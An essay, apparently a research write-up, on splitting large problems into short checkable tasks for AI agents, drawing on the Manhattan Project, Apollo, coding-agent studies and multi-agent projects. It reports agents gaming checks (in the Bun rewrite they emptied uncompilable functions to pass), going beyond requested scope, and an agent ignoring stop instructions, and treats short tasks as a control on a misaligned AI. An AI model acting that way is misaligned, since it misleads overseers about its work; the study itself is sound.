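The tables were never published in full. The printer had set about half the pages when the collapse of France's paper money stopped him. Prony's office existed to survey all the land in France, but it never sent surveyors into the countryside, and the full title of *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) calls the tables a substitute for the survey. War may explain why no surveyors went out, since according to a manual of 1808 it left Prony with little else to do. But calculating sines is also much easier to divide into small tasks than surveying land, and a person with many AI workers could easily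 drift the same way, towards work that suits the AI.

### One part and nothing more

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, deliberately limited what its workers knew. In memoir passages reprinted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, says each member understood his own part, "that, and nothing more". The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

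At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many of them just out of high school, ran machines that used magnets to separate the explosive kind of uranium from the ordinary kind. They watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range, and didn't know what the machines produced. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the plants, recalled that they beat a team of scientists in a production race because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. This is only his account, though it resembles Prony's remark about his best adders. Keeping a needle in range was a nearly complete description of the task, and an operator could see at once whether she had done it.

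Other work at Oak Ridge couldn't be reduced to watching a dial. Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled years later in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that the Oak Ridge staff could never measure how much of the explosive uranium their samples contained, although Los Alamos sent them instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see their work. He noticed workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

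The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place, so it saw no danger. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down, and that slow neutrons can start a deadly reaction with, by Feynman's estimate, less than a hundredth as much material. Feynman then toured the plant and noticed, as Segrè had not, that boxes in adjoining rooms were stacked on opposite sides of the same wall. Someone inspecting either room alone might have judged it safe.

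A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant what to do without explaining why. Feynman refused, saying people couldn't follow a set of safety rules without understanding them, and the colonel gave way after five minutes' thought. The plant's engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the buildings. A rule about the spacing of boxes would have been shorter to pass on, but nobody could have used it to work out what to do about a wall, a flood or a new kind of container.

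The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P. Feynman* confirms that Los Alamos sent him to Oak Ridge to help with safety. The details come from Feynman himself, who was a famous storyteller.

### Nine problems in three months

Feynman's other well-known story is about calculating how much energy the bomb would release. While the group waited for IBM punched-card machines, it tested the procedure on a room of women with desk calculators. As in the pin factory, each woman did only one operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, and passed index cards along. They went much faster than people who each did every step, and matched the speed predicted for the machines.

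Then the machines arrived, along with young soldiers to run them, and nobody told the soldiers what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Feynman took over the group and got permission to tell the soldiers what the work was for. They began working nights without supervision, improved the procedure, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

That is a ninefold gain, and Feynman credited all of it to telling them what the work was for. But the group also had a new boss and had started running several problems through the machines at once. The previous boss, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents that he stopped supervising anyone. Later in the same talk, a colleague puts the group's output at "nearly two problems a month", which would make the gain less than sixfold. The explanation probably helped, but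 nobody can say how much of the gain it produced.

A smaller episode is better evidence because it shows what the soldiers did with their understanding. One urgent problem ran as a deck of 50 cards that went through the machines in repeated cycles. When the soldiers found a mistake, they used to go back and redo the work. But they noticed that a mistake on one card affects only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, then their neighbours, and so on. If it spreads one card each way per cycle, it has reached nine cards after four cycles. Recalculating ten cards for four cycles means processing 40 cards instead of 200. They ran the small deck while the big one continued, then used it to correct the big one.

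In Simon's terms, they had found that the calculation was nearly decomposable. A worker who knew only to multiply two columns would have had little chance of seeing that. The excitement of helping to win the war presumably doesn't matter to an AI, but knowing how the steps affect each other does, and a task limited to one step leaves that out.

### Dividing the work again

Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that weekly colloquia were essential, although they conflicted with Groves's policy. The laboratory soon needed people who knew more than their own part of the work.

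The original plan was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In 1944, Segrè's group measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples physicists had tested earlier. In a gun, these neutrons would start the reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart before much of the plutonium had reacted. Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun in July, and in August he reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which had been a sideline. In implosion, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. He created one new division for the explosives and another for the physics of the device, and moved people into them from other groups. The laboratory tested the new bomb the following July.

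Segrè's measurement had a clear end and a definite answer, so it would make a decent short task, though judging the result took experts. The result also made much of the existing task list pointless. Segrè's group couldn't rewrite that list, just as the workers in Retelny and colleagues' online teams couldn't rewrite theirs, but Oppenheimer could reassign the whole laboratory in a few weeks.

Groves, above him, had also deliberately gathered authority. At first he was responsible only for building and running the plants. He and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science adviser, decided this would cause delays, so in late 1942 Groves took over the research too, by letting other agencies' contracts run out and replacing them with his own. He then reported very little. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he said of the trouble with the barrier,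 a porous membrane in another of the uranium plants, "That was my problem to settle." He added that nobody in his superior's position should have allowed him such freedom.

### Missiles and Apollo

After the war, American agencies began to pay groups just to make the parts fit. In 1954 the Air Force was starting work on Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, with separate contractors for the body, engines, guidance and nose cone. It hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to write the specifications for each contractor, work out how a change in one part would affect the others, and review the test results. The company couldn't make parts for the missile, so it had no products of its own to favour. At about this time, weapons designers learned to build much lighter warheads, so the missile could shrink from five engines to three. That changed the work of nearly every contractor, and none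 of them could have made the decision by looking only at its own part.

NASA's Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Boeing built the first stage of the Moon rocket, North American the second stage and the command module, Douglas the third stage and Grumman the lunar lander. At NASA's request, the telephone company AT&T set up a firm called Bellcomm in 1962 to analyse the mission as a whole. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA also hired Boeing to help check that all the companies' parts fitted together.

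Where two contractors' parts met, engineers from both sides agreed a document that fixed details such as the position of the bolts and the voltage at a plug, and neither side could then change them alone. The managers rationed weight because any weight one part of a spacecraft used was unavailable to the others, as with area on a chip. From 1967 a board under George Low, who ran the spacecraft programme, met regularly to decide on proposed changes, and the people responsible for the affected parts attended. NASA also had enough engineers of its own to argue with its contractors.

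Even this arrangement let errors through. An oxygen tank on Apollo 13 burst on the way to the Moon in 1970. In 1965 the maker of the command module had revised its specification so that ground crews could power the tank's heaters at 65 volts instead of 28. The tank's maker never replaced the heaters' safety switches, which were suitable only for 28 volts. Reviewers at both companies and at NASA overlooked this, and nobody tested the switches at the higher voltage. Two weeks before the launch, technicians ran the heaters for hours to empty the tank. The switches failed, and the heat ruined the insulation on the wires inside. The tank's maker had the correct voltage in writing but did not act on it, much as agents in CooperBench ignored messages.

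### Was it only secrecy?

The Manhattan Project is imperfect evidence about dividing problems, because Groves divided the work to stop spies rather than to suit the work itself. Many of the divisions were badly placed, and the troubles at Oak Ridge exaggerate the problems a sensible division would cause. Groves claimed that his rule also made people more productive by keeping them to their own jobs, but he was defending his own policy.

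Secrecy can't explain all of these failures. Prony's adders and the makers of the oxygen tank had no secrets to protect, but a rounding rule in the first case and a voltage in the second were still lost between the people who divided the work and the people who did it.

Short tasks are also meant to limit the harm an AI with bad aims can do, much as Groves restricted information to limit the harm a spy could do. Anyone who adopts them for that reason should expect some of the problems Oak Ridge had. Los Alamos had the opposite problem. Information moved more freely there, and Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

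### Knowing enough to doubt

A person who assigns tasks to AI can reorganise the work, as Oppenheimer could, and read every result if there is time, but telling when a result is wrong is much harder.

Feynman once finished a calculation so elaborate that he couldn't explain why the answer came out as it did. When he began to describe it to Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first nuclear reactor, Fermi asked him to wait, predicted the answer and gave a simple reason for it. Someone like Fermi can check a month of other people's arithmetic in a few minutes, but only after a career in the subject.

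Groves was an engineer and needed such people to do the doubting for him, but he had very few. In Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, another passage from the memoir, Groves explains that he was confident Ernest Lawrence could run Los Alamos, but couldn't take him away from the magnetic separation of uranium because he would have had to drop that process without him. Thousands of operators did the work by watching dials, but it still depended on one man who could develop the machines. The scientists were the hardest component of the project for Groves to replace. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, says he understood that they were crucial but only one of many components.

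Feynman also tells a story that supports the other side. A few months after his first visit to Oak Ridge, two engineers showed him the plans for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. He couldn't read the drawings and was too embarrassed to say so. He didn't know whether a small cross in a square was a valve or a window, so he pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting to hear that it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes up and down the drawings, looked at each other, and told him he was absolutely right.

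Feynman called this sensational luck and swore it was true. If the story is true, a person who doesn't understand a design can still ask the question that exposes its flaw. But the two engineers had to find the flaw and admit to it, because Feynman couldn't have known they were wrong if they had told him the valve was fine.

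## How programmers split work for coding assistants

Many programmers now work with AI much as the proposal describes. They use *coding agents*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which can read and change a program's files, run commands and test the result. Habits vary, but careful programmers follow about five steps.

Programmers start with a written specification of what the software should do, because instructions typed into a chat are lost when the session ends, and neither a colleague nor the next agent can read them. Agents usually write the draft, and programmers discover what they have left undecided when they read it. One of the 21 practitioners interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reads each draft asking "is that what I want?"

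The next step is to plan the work. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code advises users to have the agent explore the code and plan the change before it writes anything, because an agent that starts at once may solve the wrong problem. Changing a few lines of a plan is also easier than correcting a finished program, which can mean starting again. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), based on observing 19 experienced developers and reading online discussions, found that people cope with supervising agents partly by concentrating their effort on planning.

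The plan then becomes a list of small tasks, each with an acceptance test that states what the finished piece must do. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe a strict version that they use. Each task goes to a new agent, which sees only that task, some fixed rules and a list of the files it may change. The file list matters because agents often do more than people ask. In a test that Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not specify what was out of scope, and in none when it did.

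The programmer reviews each change before asking for the next. A mistake is easier to find in 50 new lines than in 1,000, and no later code depends on it yet. Anthropic suggests asking for evidence, such as the output of a test, instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished.

When a task goes wrong, the programmer discards the attempt and starts again with a new agent and a better description. An agent works from the record of its conversation, which includes its failed attempts. A developer in Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues' *Sharp Tools* (2025) complained that the agent didn't understand the effects of its earlier bad code and was "doubling down by adding more code". *CodeDelegator* (2026) automates this restarting. One agent gives each subtask to a fresh worker, and if the worker fails, the first agent rewrites the instructions for another fresh worker or splits the subtask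 differently.

Abdo and Brom's logs cover nine jobs done with their version, including books as well as software, with 581 planned tasks in total, or about 65 per job. After every block of tasks, the agent in charge looked for changed files that weren't on any task's list. It recorded such changes in 11 of its 247 checks, but most came from Abdo and Brom's own requests partway through or from the computer's environment, and the workers left only one in the project folder. The agent was instructed to stop work every time, but did so in only four of the 11 cases. A person could take over the checking, but would have 247 checks to do.

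### Adding billing to a web service

Suppose a web service converts images for customers who each pay $20 a month. The owner wants that price to cover the first 1,000 conversions and to charge two cents for each one after that. A customer who converts 1,500 images would owe $20 + 500 × $0.02 = $30. Customers should also be able to see their bill so far and set a limit on it.

The obvious way to split the work is by the program's layers, which are the database that stores the information, the server that does the calculations, and the interface the customer sees.

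| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| Database: hold a record of each conversion, with the customer and the time | Add a record by hand and read it back |
| Server: count a customer's records for the month, work out the bill and apply the limit | 1,500 made-up records give a bill of $30 |
| Interface: show the conversions and the bill, and let the customer set a limit | Given made-up figures of 1,500 and $30, the page shows both |

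All three tasks pass, but at the end of the first month every customer gets a bill for $20, because none of the tasks included writing a record when the service converts an image. The database worker made a place for the records and the server worker counted them, but each saw only the records in their own checks.

The other common division uses narrow features that each run from the customer's screen to the database and back.

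| Task | Check |
|---|---|
| Count: record each conversion and show the customer the month's total | Convert three images, and the page shows 3 |
| Bill: at the end of the month, charge for conversions beyond 1,000 | A test customer with 1,500 conversions gets a bill for $30 |
| Limit: let the customer set a maximum bill, and refuse conversions beyond it | With a limit of $25, the service refuses the 1,251st conversion |

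The first check now exposes a missing record, because someone has to convert real images and confirm that the number changes. It requires no knowledge of databases, so it is closer to a short, checkable task than anything in the first table.

But three workers now each decide what a month is. Suppose the billing worker uses calendar months and the limit worker resets the count every 30 days. A customer with a $25 limit starts on 1 January and reaches it on the 20th. The service refuses further conversions until the count resets on the 31st, when the customer converts another 500 images. January's bill covers 1,750 conversions and comes to $35, $10 over the limit, even though every task passed its check. This error would have been less likely in the division by layer, because one worker wrote all the counting.

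A programmer can prevent the error by having one worker write the code that counts a month's conversions and telling the others to use it, much as Parnas would have hidden the definition of a month in a module. But the programmer has to realise beforehand that the bill and the limit both depend on that definition. A test that simulates a whole year would also catch the error, if somebody thinks to write it.

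### Whole issues or one step at a time

Kumar and colleagues watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in programs they had worked on before. Some developers gave the agent the whole issue. Others split the issue into steps and asked for the next one only when they were satisfied with the last. The developers counted an issue as solved if they would submit the fix after at most some final set-up or testing. Those who handed over whole issues solved 38% of them, and those who went step by step solved 83%.

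The developers chose their own method, so the gap may partly reflect differences between those who chose each one. Developers who worked step by step also read the existing code more often (on 83% of issues, against 60%), supplied more of their own knowledge and wrote more prompts (11 per issue, against seven). However, one developer reported handing over self-contained issues whole and giving more guidance on issues that touched several parts of the program, which would leave the harder work to the step-by-step method.

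The two success rates don't fit the paper's other counts either. Developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and solved 16 of the remaining 29. The step-by-step group worked on 18 of the original 33. If it solved 83% of its issues, it had at least 12 of the 16 successes, and the others solved at most 4 of 15, or 27%. If the 38% rate for the others is right instead, the step-by-step rate was nearer 70%. The step-by-step group did better in both cases, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and most of the developers had never used this kind of tool.

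In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) found that developers who knew the tools also worked in small steps. Between August and October 2025, they observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 more. Two of the 13 had plans of more than 70 steps but never asked the agent to carry out more than six at once. The typical developer asked for 1.8 steps per prompt. Nine of the 13, all working in fields they knew, reviewed every change. The survey also gives a rough picture of which pieces of work respondents thought agents could handle.

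| Kind of work | Respondents who found agents suitable | Respondents who found them unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning, such as a system's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and other specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
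| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The respondents came from AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and probably liked AI more than most programmers do. Even they mostly trusted agents to carry out a good plan, and trusted them much less to make one.

### Whether the pieces still have to be small

Models have improved a great deal since then, and some programmers had already stopped dividing work into such small tasks. One respondent to Huang and colleagues wrote that tasks had to be "pretty small" a few months earlier, but that new models were surprisingly good at larger ones. A practitioner told Agarwal and colleagues that prompting the agent directly worked far better than detailed plans. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes a program that an AI wrote entirely, under one user's direction. Almost half of the user's 678 instructions contained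 several steps, though some of these were housekeeping, such as saving the changes once the tests passed and updating a to-do list.

Others return to small tasks partway through a job. One developer in Kumar and colleagues' study first gave the agent a whole issue and got a good structure back. Once the work needed more context, the agent made errors and the developer had to guide it closely. Abdo and Brom were still using dozens of tasks per job in autumn 2026, though partly to prevent unrequested changes, which a more capable model may make just as readily.

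Long tasks still need people along the way, according to evidence from inside the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' successful research tasks over the previous six months included many that would take a person four to eight hours, and that over half of these had involved at least one human intervention. It didn't explain what the interventions were. They could have been as simple as approving a command, which takes a few seconds and no special knowledge, or they could have involved noticing that the agent had misread an experiment and sending it back, which may take most of the understanding that the experiment required. If most of the interventions were corrections of this kind, a six-hour task with one correction halfway through is better described as two three-hour tasks that a person divided while the work was under way.

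The figure also covers only successes, leaving out tasks that people tried to rescue but couldn't. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, which remained with the researchers.

Sometimes programmers do a task themselves instead of splitting it with an assistant. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. The German company had the same difficulty with its contractors, over months instead of minutes.

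### Specification-first development

Some programmers want the specification to determine the code for as long as the software exists. In this approach, called spec-driven development, they change the specification first, and agents then update the code to match. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide for people adopting the method, cites studies in which specifications refined by people cut errors in AI-written code by up to 50%. It also claims that several agents can build different components from one specification without conflicts. That is possible only if the specification defines everything the components share, such as how many days count as a month.

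In the most striking success that Abdo and Brom cite, an agent wrote a specification for restructuring a program of 717,725 lines and revised it in 14 rounds by comparing it with the existing code. It then made the whole change at once and spent 17 rounds checking the result against the specification. It fixed 201 defects across the 31 rounds before any person ran the program. But this is one project, and restructuring is unusually easy to specify because the program should do exactly what it did before. A new feature, such as billing, has no old version to compare it with.

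Agarwal and colleagues found that everyday practice is less orderly. They studied online discussions and 266 active public projects as well as their interviews. Most people wrote specifications only for larger pieces of work, and an estimated 82% of the specifications in the projects described new features. People fixed bugs by asking the agent directly, and one practitioner said there was no time for a specification when the live system needed an urgent repair. These repairs can change what the program does without updating the specification. If the specification says that a login expires after 30 minutes and someone later changes the code to 60, an agent that reads the specification may change it back. Automatic checks can detect that the code and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

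One team found that the method took about twice as long as ordinary prompting and used two to three times as many *tokens*, the units of text by which AI companies charge. After months of use, the team couldn't show that the code was better. Most of the practitioners found agents more reliable with specifications, but they couldn't tell whether this was due to the specifications or to improvements in the models over the same period.

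A more serious problem is that most users read only part of the specifications or asked another agent to review them. Agents also wrote most of the tests. If an agent defines a month as 30 days in a billing specification, then writes the code and tests to match, every test will pass even if that definition is wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is reasonable when a person has written or at least read the tests. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people should write or approve the acceptance tests even if agents do everything else.

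They also suggest that the benefit may come from writing the specification rather than from the document itself, because writing it forces programmers to decide what they want. Any habit of planning before asking might help as much. They propose giving some agents a specification, withholding a finished one from others, and having a third group work without anyone writing one. If the first two groups did equally well, and better than the third, the benefit would come from the person's thinking. People then couldn't save effort by having an AI write the specification for them to skim.

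### What the programmers knew beforehand

Every developer in *Sharp Tools* had recently contributed to the program they were working on, so the study can't show how newcomers would have done. It does show that the developers' knowledge mattered. They solved 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent something it couldn't have learned from the issue or the test results, such as a project convention, compared with two of the seven where they didn't.

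Developers supplied much of this knowledge late. It appeared in 49% of their prompts asking for new code and 65% of those asking the agent to improve code it had already written. Among developers who managed other people, the figures were 45% and 75%. In the billing example, someone who has worked on the service for years knows that it automatically repeats a conversion that takes too long, so a customer might pay twice for one image. They may not think of this while writing the tasks, but they will recognise the problem at once if a test bill shows 1,502 conversions instead of 1,500. A newcomer could conclude from the same bill that two extra conversions had taken place.

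General experience can partly make up for not knowing a field. Five of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed were working outside their own fields. Three of them set the requirements and let the agent lead the work, without necessarily reading the code, but they watched its decisions and the program's behaviour closely and rejected additions they didn't want. One had an agent draft a plan for an unfamiliar job, then checked that each step could be tested. These people weren't beginners, though, and 11 of the 13 developers and 65 of the 99 survey respondents called their existing expertise critical to using agents well.

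Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and includes many people with little experience. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude read each session and rated how much the user knew about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

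The gap may be smaller than it looks. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and a passing test counted toward verified success, so users who ask for tests are likely to score higher on both. The rate of at least partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, rose only from 77% for novices to 91% or 92%.

Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who has never written a program counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spot the case it gets wrong. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. Claude took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert and about five for each instruction from a novice. Knowing the subject therefore seems to let people hand over larger pieces of work, while novices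 have to take smaller steps and are less able to check each one.

Newcomers can now get a specification without that knowledge. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) reports 27 prompts in student projects that asked an agent to write one, the shortest of them four words long. In six of the projects, an agent had added every specification. The students then had a specification and often a program that followed it, but they still needed to know enough to notice if one of its rules was wrong.

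Experienced developers learned mostly by doing the kind of work they now hand over to coding assistants. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said they keep some tasks for themselves when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

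## Large AI projects that had a known answer to check against

The developers in those studies mostly gave AI a few steps at a time. Since late 2025, systems of many AI agents have finished far longer jobs: solving a puzzle of more than a million moves, writing a compiler that can build an operating system, and rewriting a half-million-line program in another language. These jobs are the strongest evidence so far that hard problems can be divided into short AI tasks. But in all three, people already had either the method or a *test oracle*, a trusted way to check whether an output is right, such as a reference program, a test suite or a proof checker.

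### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves and 20 discs take 1,048,575.

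Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small OpenAI model make all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle. If the chance of a mistake on each move is e, the chance of a run with no mistakes is (1 − e) to the power 1,048,575, which reaches 50% only when e is about 6.6 in 10 million. The model's actual error rate was around 1 in 1,000. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go did well only up to five or six discs, which take 31 and 63 moves.

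Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of the model, asked several copies for the same move, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each copy is right 999 times in 1,000 and, in the worst case, the wrong copies all agree with each other. For any series of votes that ends with the wrong move three ahead, changing each wrong vote to right and each right vote to wrong gives a series that ends with the right move three ahead. The second series is 999³, or about 997 million, times as likely as the first, so the right move is that many times as likely to be accepted. The same argument works for other leads.

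| Lead required | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a clean run of 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

With a lead of three, the system made no mistakes. It needed a little over three million accepted answers, since most moves took only three votes.

The division came from a known strategy, which the researchers wrote into every prompt. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disc, the worker moves that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A worker therefore needs to know only the last move and where the 20 discs are, so workers pass each other just a few dozen numbers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a very short program could play the whole game. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out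 a plan reliably, and they left open how to find good divisions. In a small follow-up, agents wrote their own divisions for multiplying five- and six-digit numbers, and the answers improved greatly, but the way to divide that problem is also well known and taught in schools.

During the run, copies of the model voted on each move instead of a person checking it. Voting works only if each step has one right answer that the copies usually find and their mistakes are independent. On a sample of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. But one move in the full run took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model misread the same peg, taking the bottom disc for the top one.

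### When one move is too small a piece

The assumption that mistakes are independent turns out to be fragile. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried single moves and voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places on a one-row board by sliding and jumping. They also put the full strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of games that take 143 moves, 16% of those that take 168, and none of those that take 195.

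The model was nearly always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If each copy is right 40% of the time, voting until one move leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

When copies of the model disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves instead of one and combined the forecasts made from neighbouring positions. This method solved 76% of the 195-move games. Planning ahead apparently let the model notice that a bad move led nowhere, which it can't do when it considers only one move. Asking for one move at a time was therefore not the most reliable way to divide the task, even with the method known and every rule written down. They also found that different models make mistakes on different moves, so a vote among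 a mix of models might be more accurate than a vote among copies of one.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment he ran at Anthropic early in 2026, in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. He specified some of the design but gave the agents no list of tasks and put no agent in charge. Each agent picked whatever looked like the next most obvious problem and claimed it by putting a text file in a shared folder.

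This worked because a compiler test suite contains hundreds of independent tests, and each failing test is a ready-made task with its own check. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

When the agents moved on to the kernel of the Linux operating system, their work was no longer divided. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They already had a good check, since a kernel either runs or doesn't, but they couldn't use it to decide where each agent should work.

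Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, for comparison. A compiler handles each of a kernel's many files separately, so he wrote a program that compiled most of them with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If one of 4,096 files is faulty, halving the possibilities each time finds it in 12 tries. The agents could then work in parallel again, because each had different files and therefore different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so further tests had to look for those pairs.

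Here the decomposer didn't have to know which parts interacted, because testing revealed this. That makes the project better evidence against the first premise of the standard objection than any of the simulations. But the method required more than right answers from GCC. The files GCC compiled were interchangeable with the agents' files, so a failure of the whole could be traced to a part. Someone with only a list of right answers couldn't trace failures this way, and neither could the 16 agents before they used GCC.

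The project also needed a compiler that people had spent decades improving, and Carlini's own knowledge of how to use one. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the feedback around the agents, and that the check has to be nearly perfect or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The agents never got their compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code came to more than 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Agents also often rewrote functions the program already had, much as Naur's group B did, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

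Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the review (Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. The project fits that conclusion, since most of what a C compiler should do could be learned from GCC and the test suites.

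### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes, and the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code with most such mistakes. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he did it in 11 days in May by directing up to 64 agents at a time, for about $165,000 at list prices.

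Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so this is a company's account of its own tools. But the result is evidently in use, since Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

The agents worked through three lists in turn:

1. The 1,448 files of the old program, averaging about 370 lines each. Agents translated them one by one.
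2. About 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported in the translation, or 250 for each of 64 agents.
3. The failing tests. On the first full run 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did.

Sumner wrote none of these lists. The first was the division that he and his colleagues had made over five years, and the compiler and the tests produced the other two. He did write a guide to translating Zig into Rust, which he worked out with Claude in about three hours and tried on three files first. He also decided to translate everything at once and as literally as possible, partly because he had once ported someone else's program the same way.

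Sumner could keep the old division of the code except in one place, where it needed new boundaries and his planning fell short. In Zig, Bun was a single unit, but he wanted about 100 packages in Rust, which can't depend on each other in a circle. He calls these circular dependencies the trickiest errors of the project. He had tried to remove them before the rewrite but hadn't removed enough, so he had agents work out where each piece of code should go and then move it.

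Agents also passed a check without doing the job. When they were asked to get all the packages to compile, they emptied the functions that wouldn't compile. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's test suite makes over a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so it could test both versions. The whole suite passed before Sumner merged the new code, but 19 known faults still got through. In one, an agent had used 64 as a placeholder, with a note that a later phase would supply the real value, and none did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could record from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects have. Most of the other faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the released Rust version skips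 certain checks, along with any other work done inside them.

The agents made 6,502 sets of changes. A person spending one minute on each would have needed 108 hours, almost ten hours a day, and would have had to read about 155 lines a minute. Sumner read a good deal of the code, but he mainly checked that the reviewing agents were doing their job. The safety argument for short tasks depends on a person checking them, and no person checked most of these. The tests could show that the new Bun behaved like the old one in a million specific ways, but they weren't designed to find something that an agent had added on purpose. The team ran 11 rounds of security review after the merge.

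### Proofs with a blueprint

Mathematics has a stricter check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Someone must write the proof in Lean's language, which takes a lot of work when the proof is long. Mathematicians divide that work with a *blueprint*, a version of the proof in ordinary language, broken into small lemmas (intermediate results), with a chart of which lemmas use which. They first translate the statement of each lemma into Lean. Anyone can then prove one lemma while relying on others that nobody has proved yet. Once every lemma is proved, Lean confirms the whole theorem.

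This satisfies several of the six claims. The statement of a lemma contains nearly everything a worker needs to prove it, Lean checks the proof, and the proved lemmas combine automatically. Nobody has to trust the worker, so an AI can do the job as safely as a volunteer.

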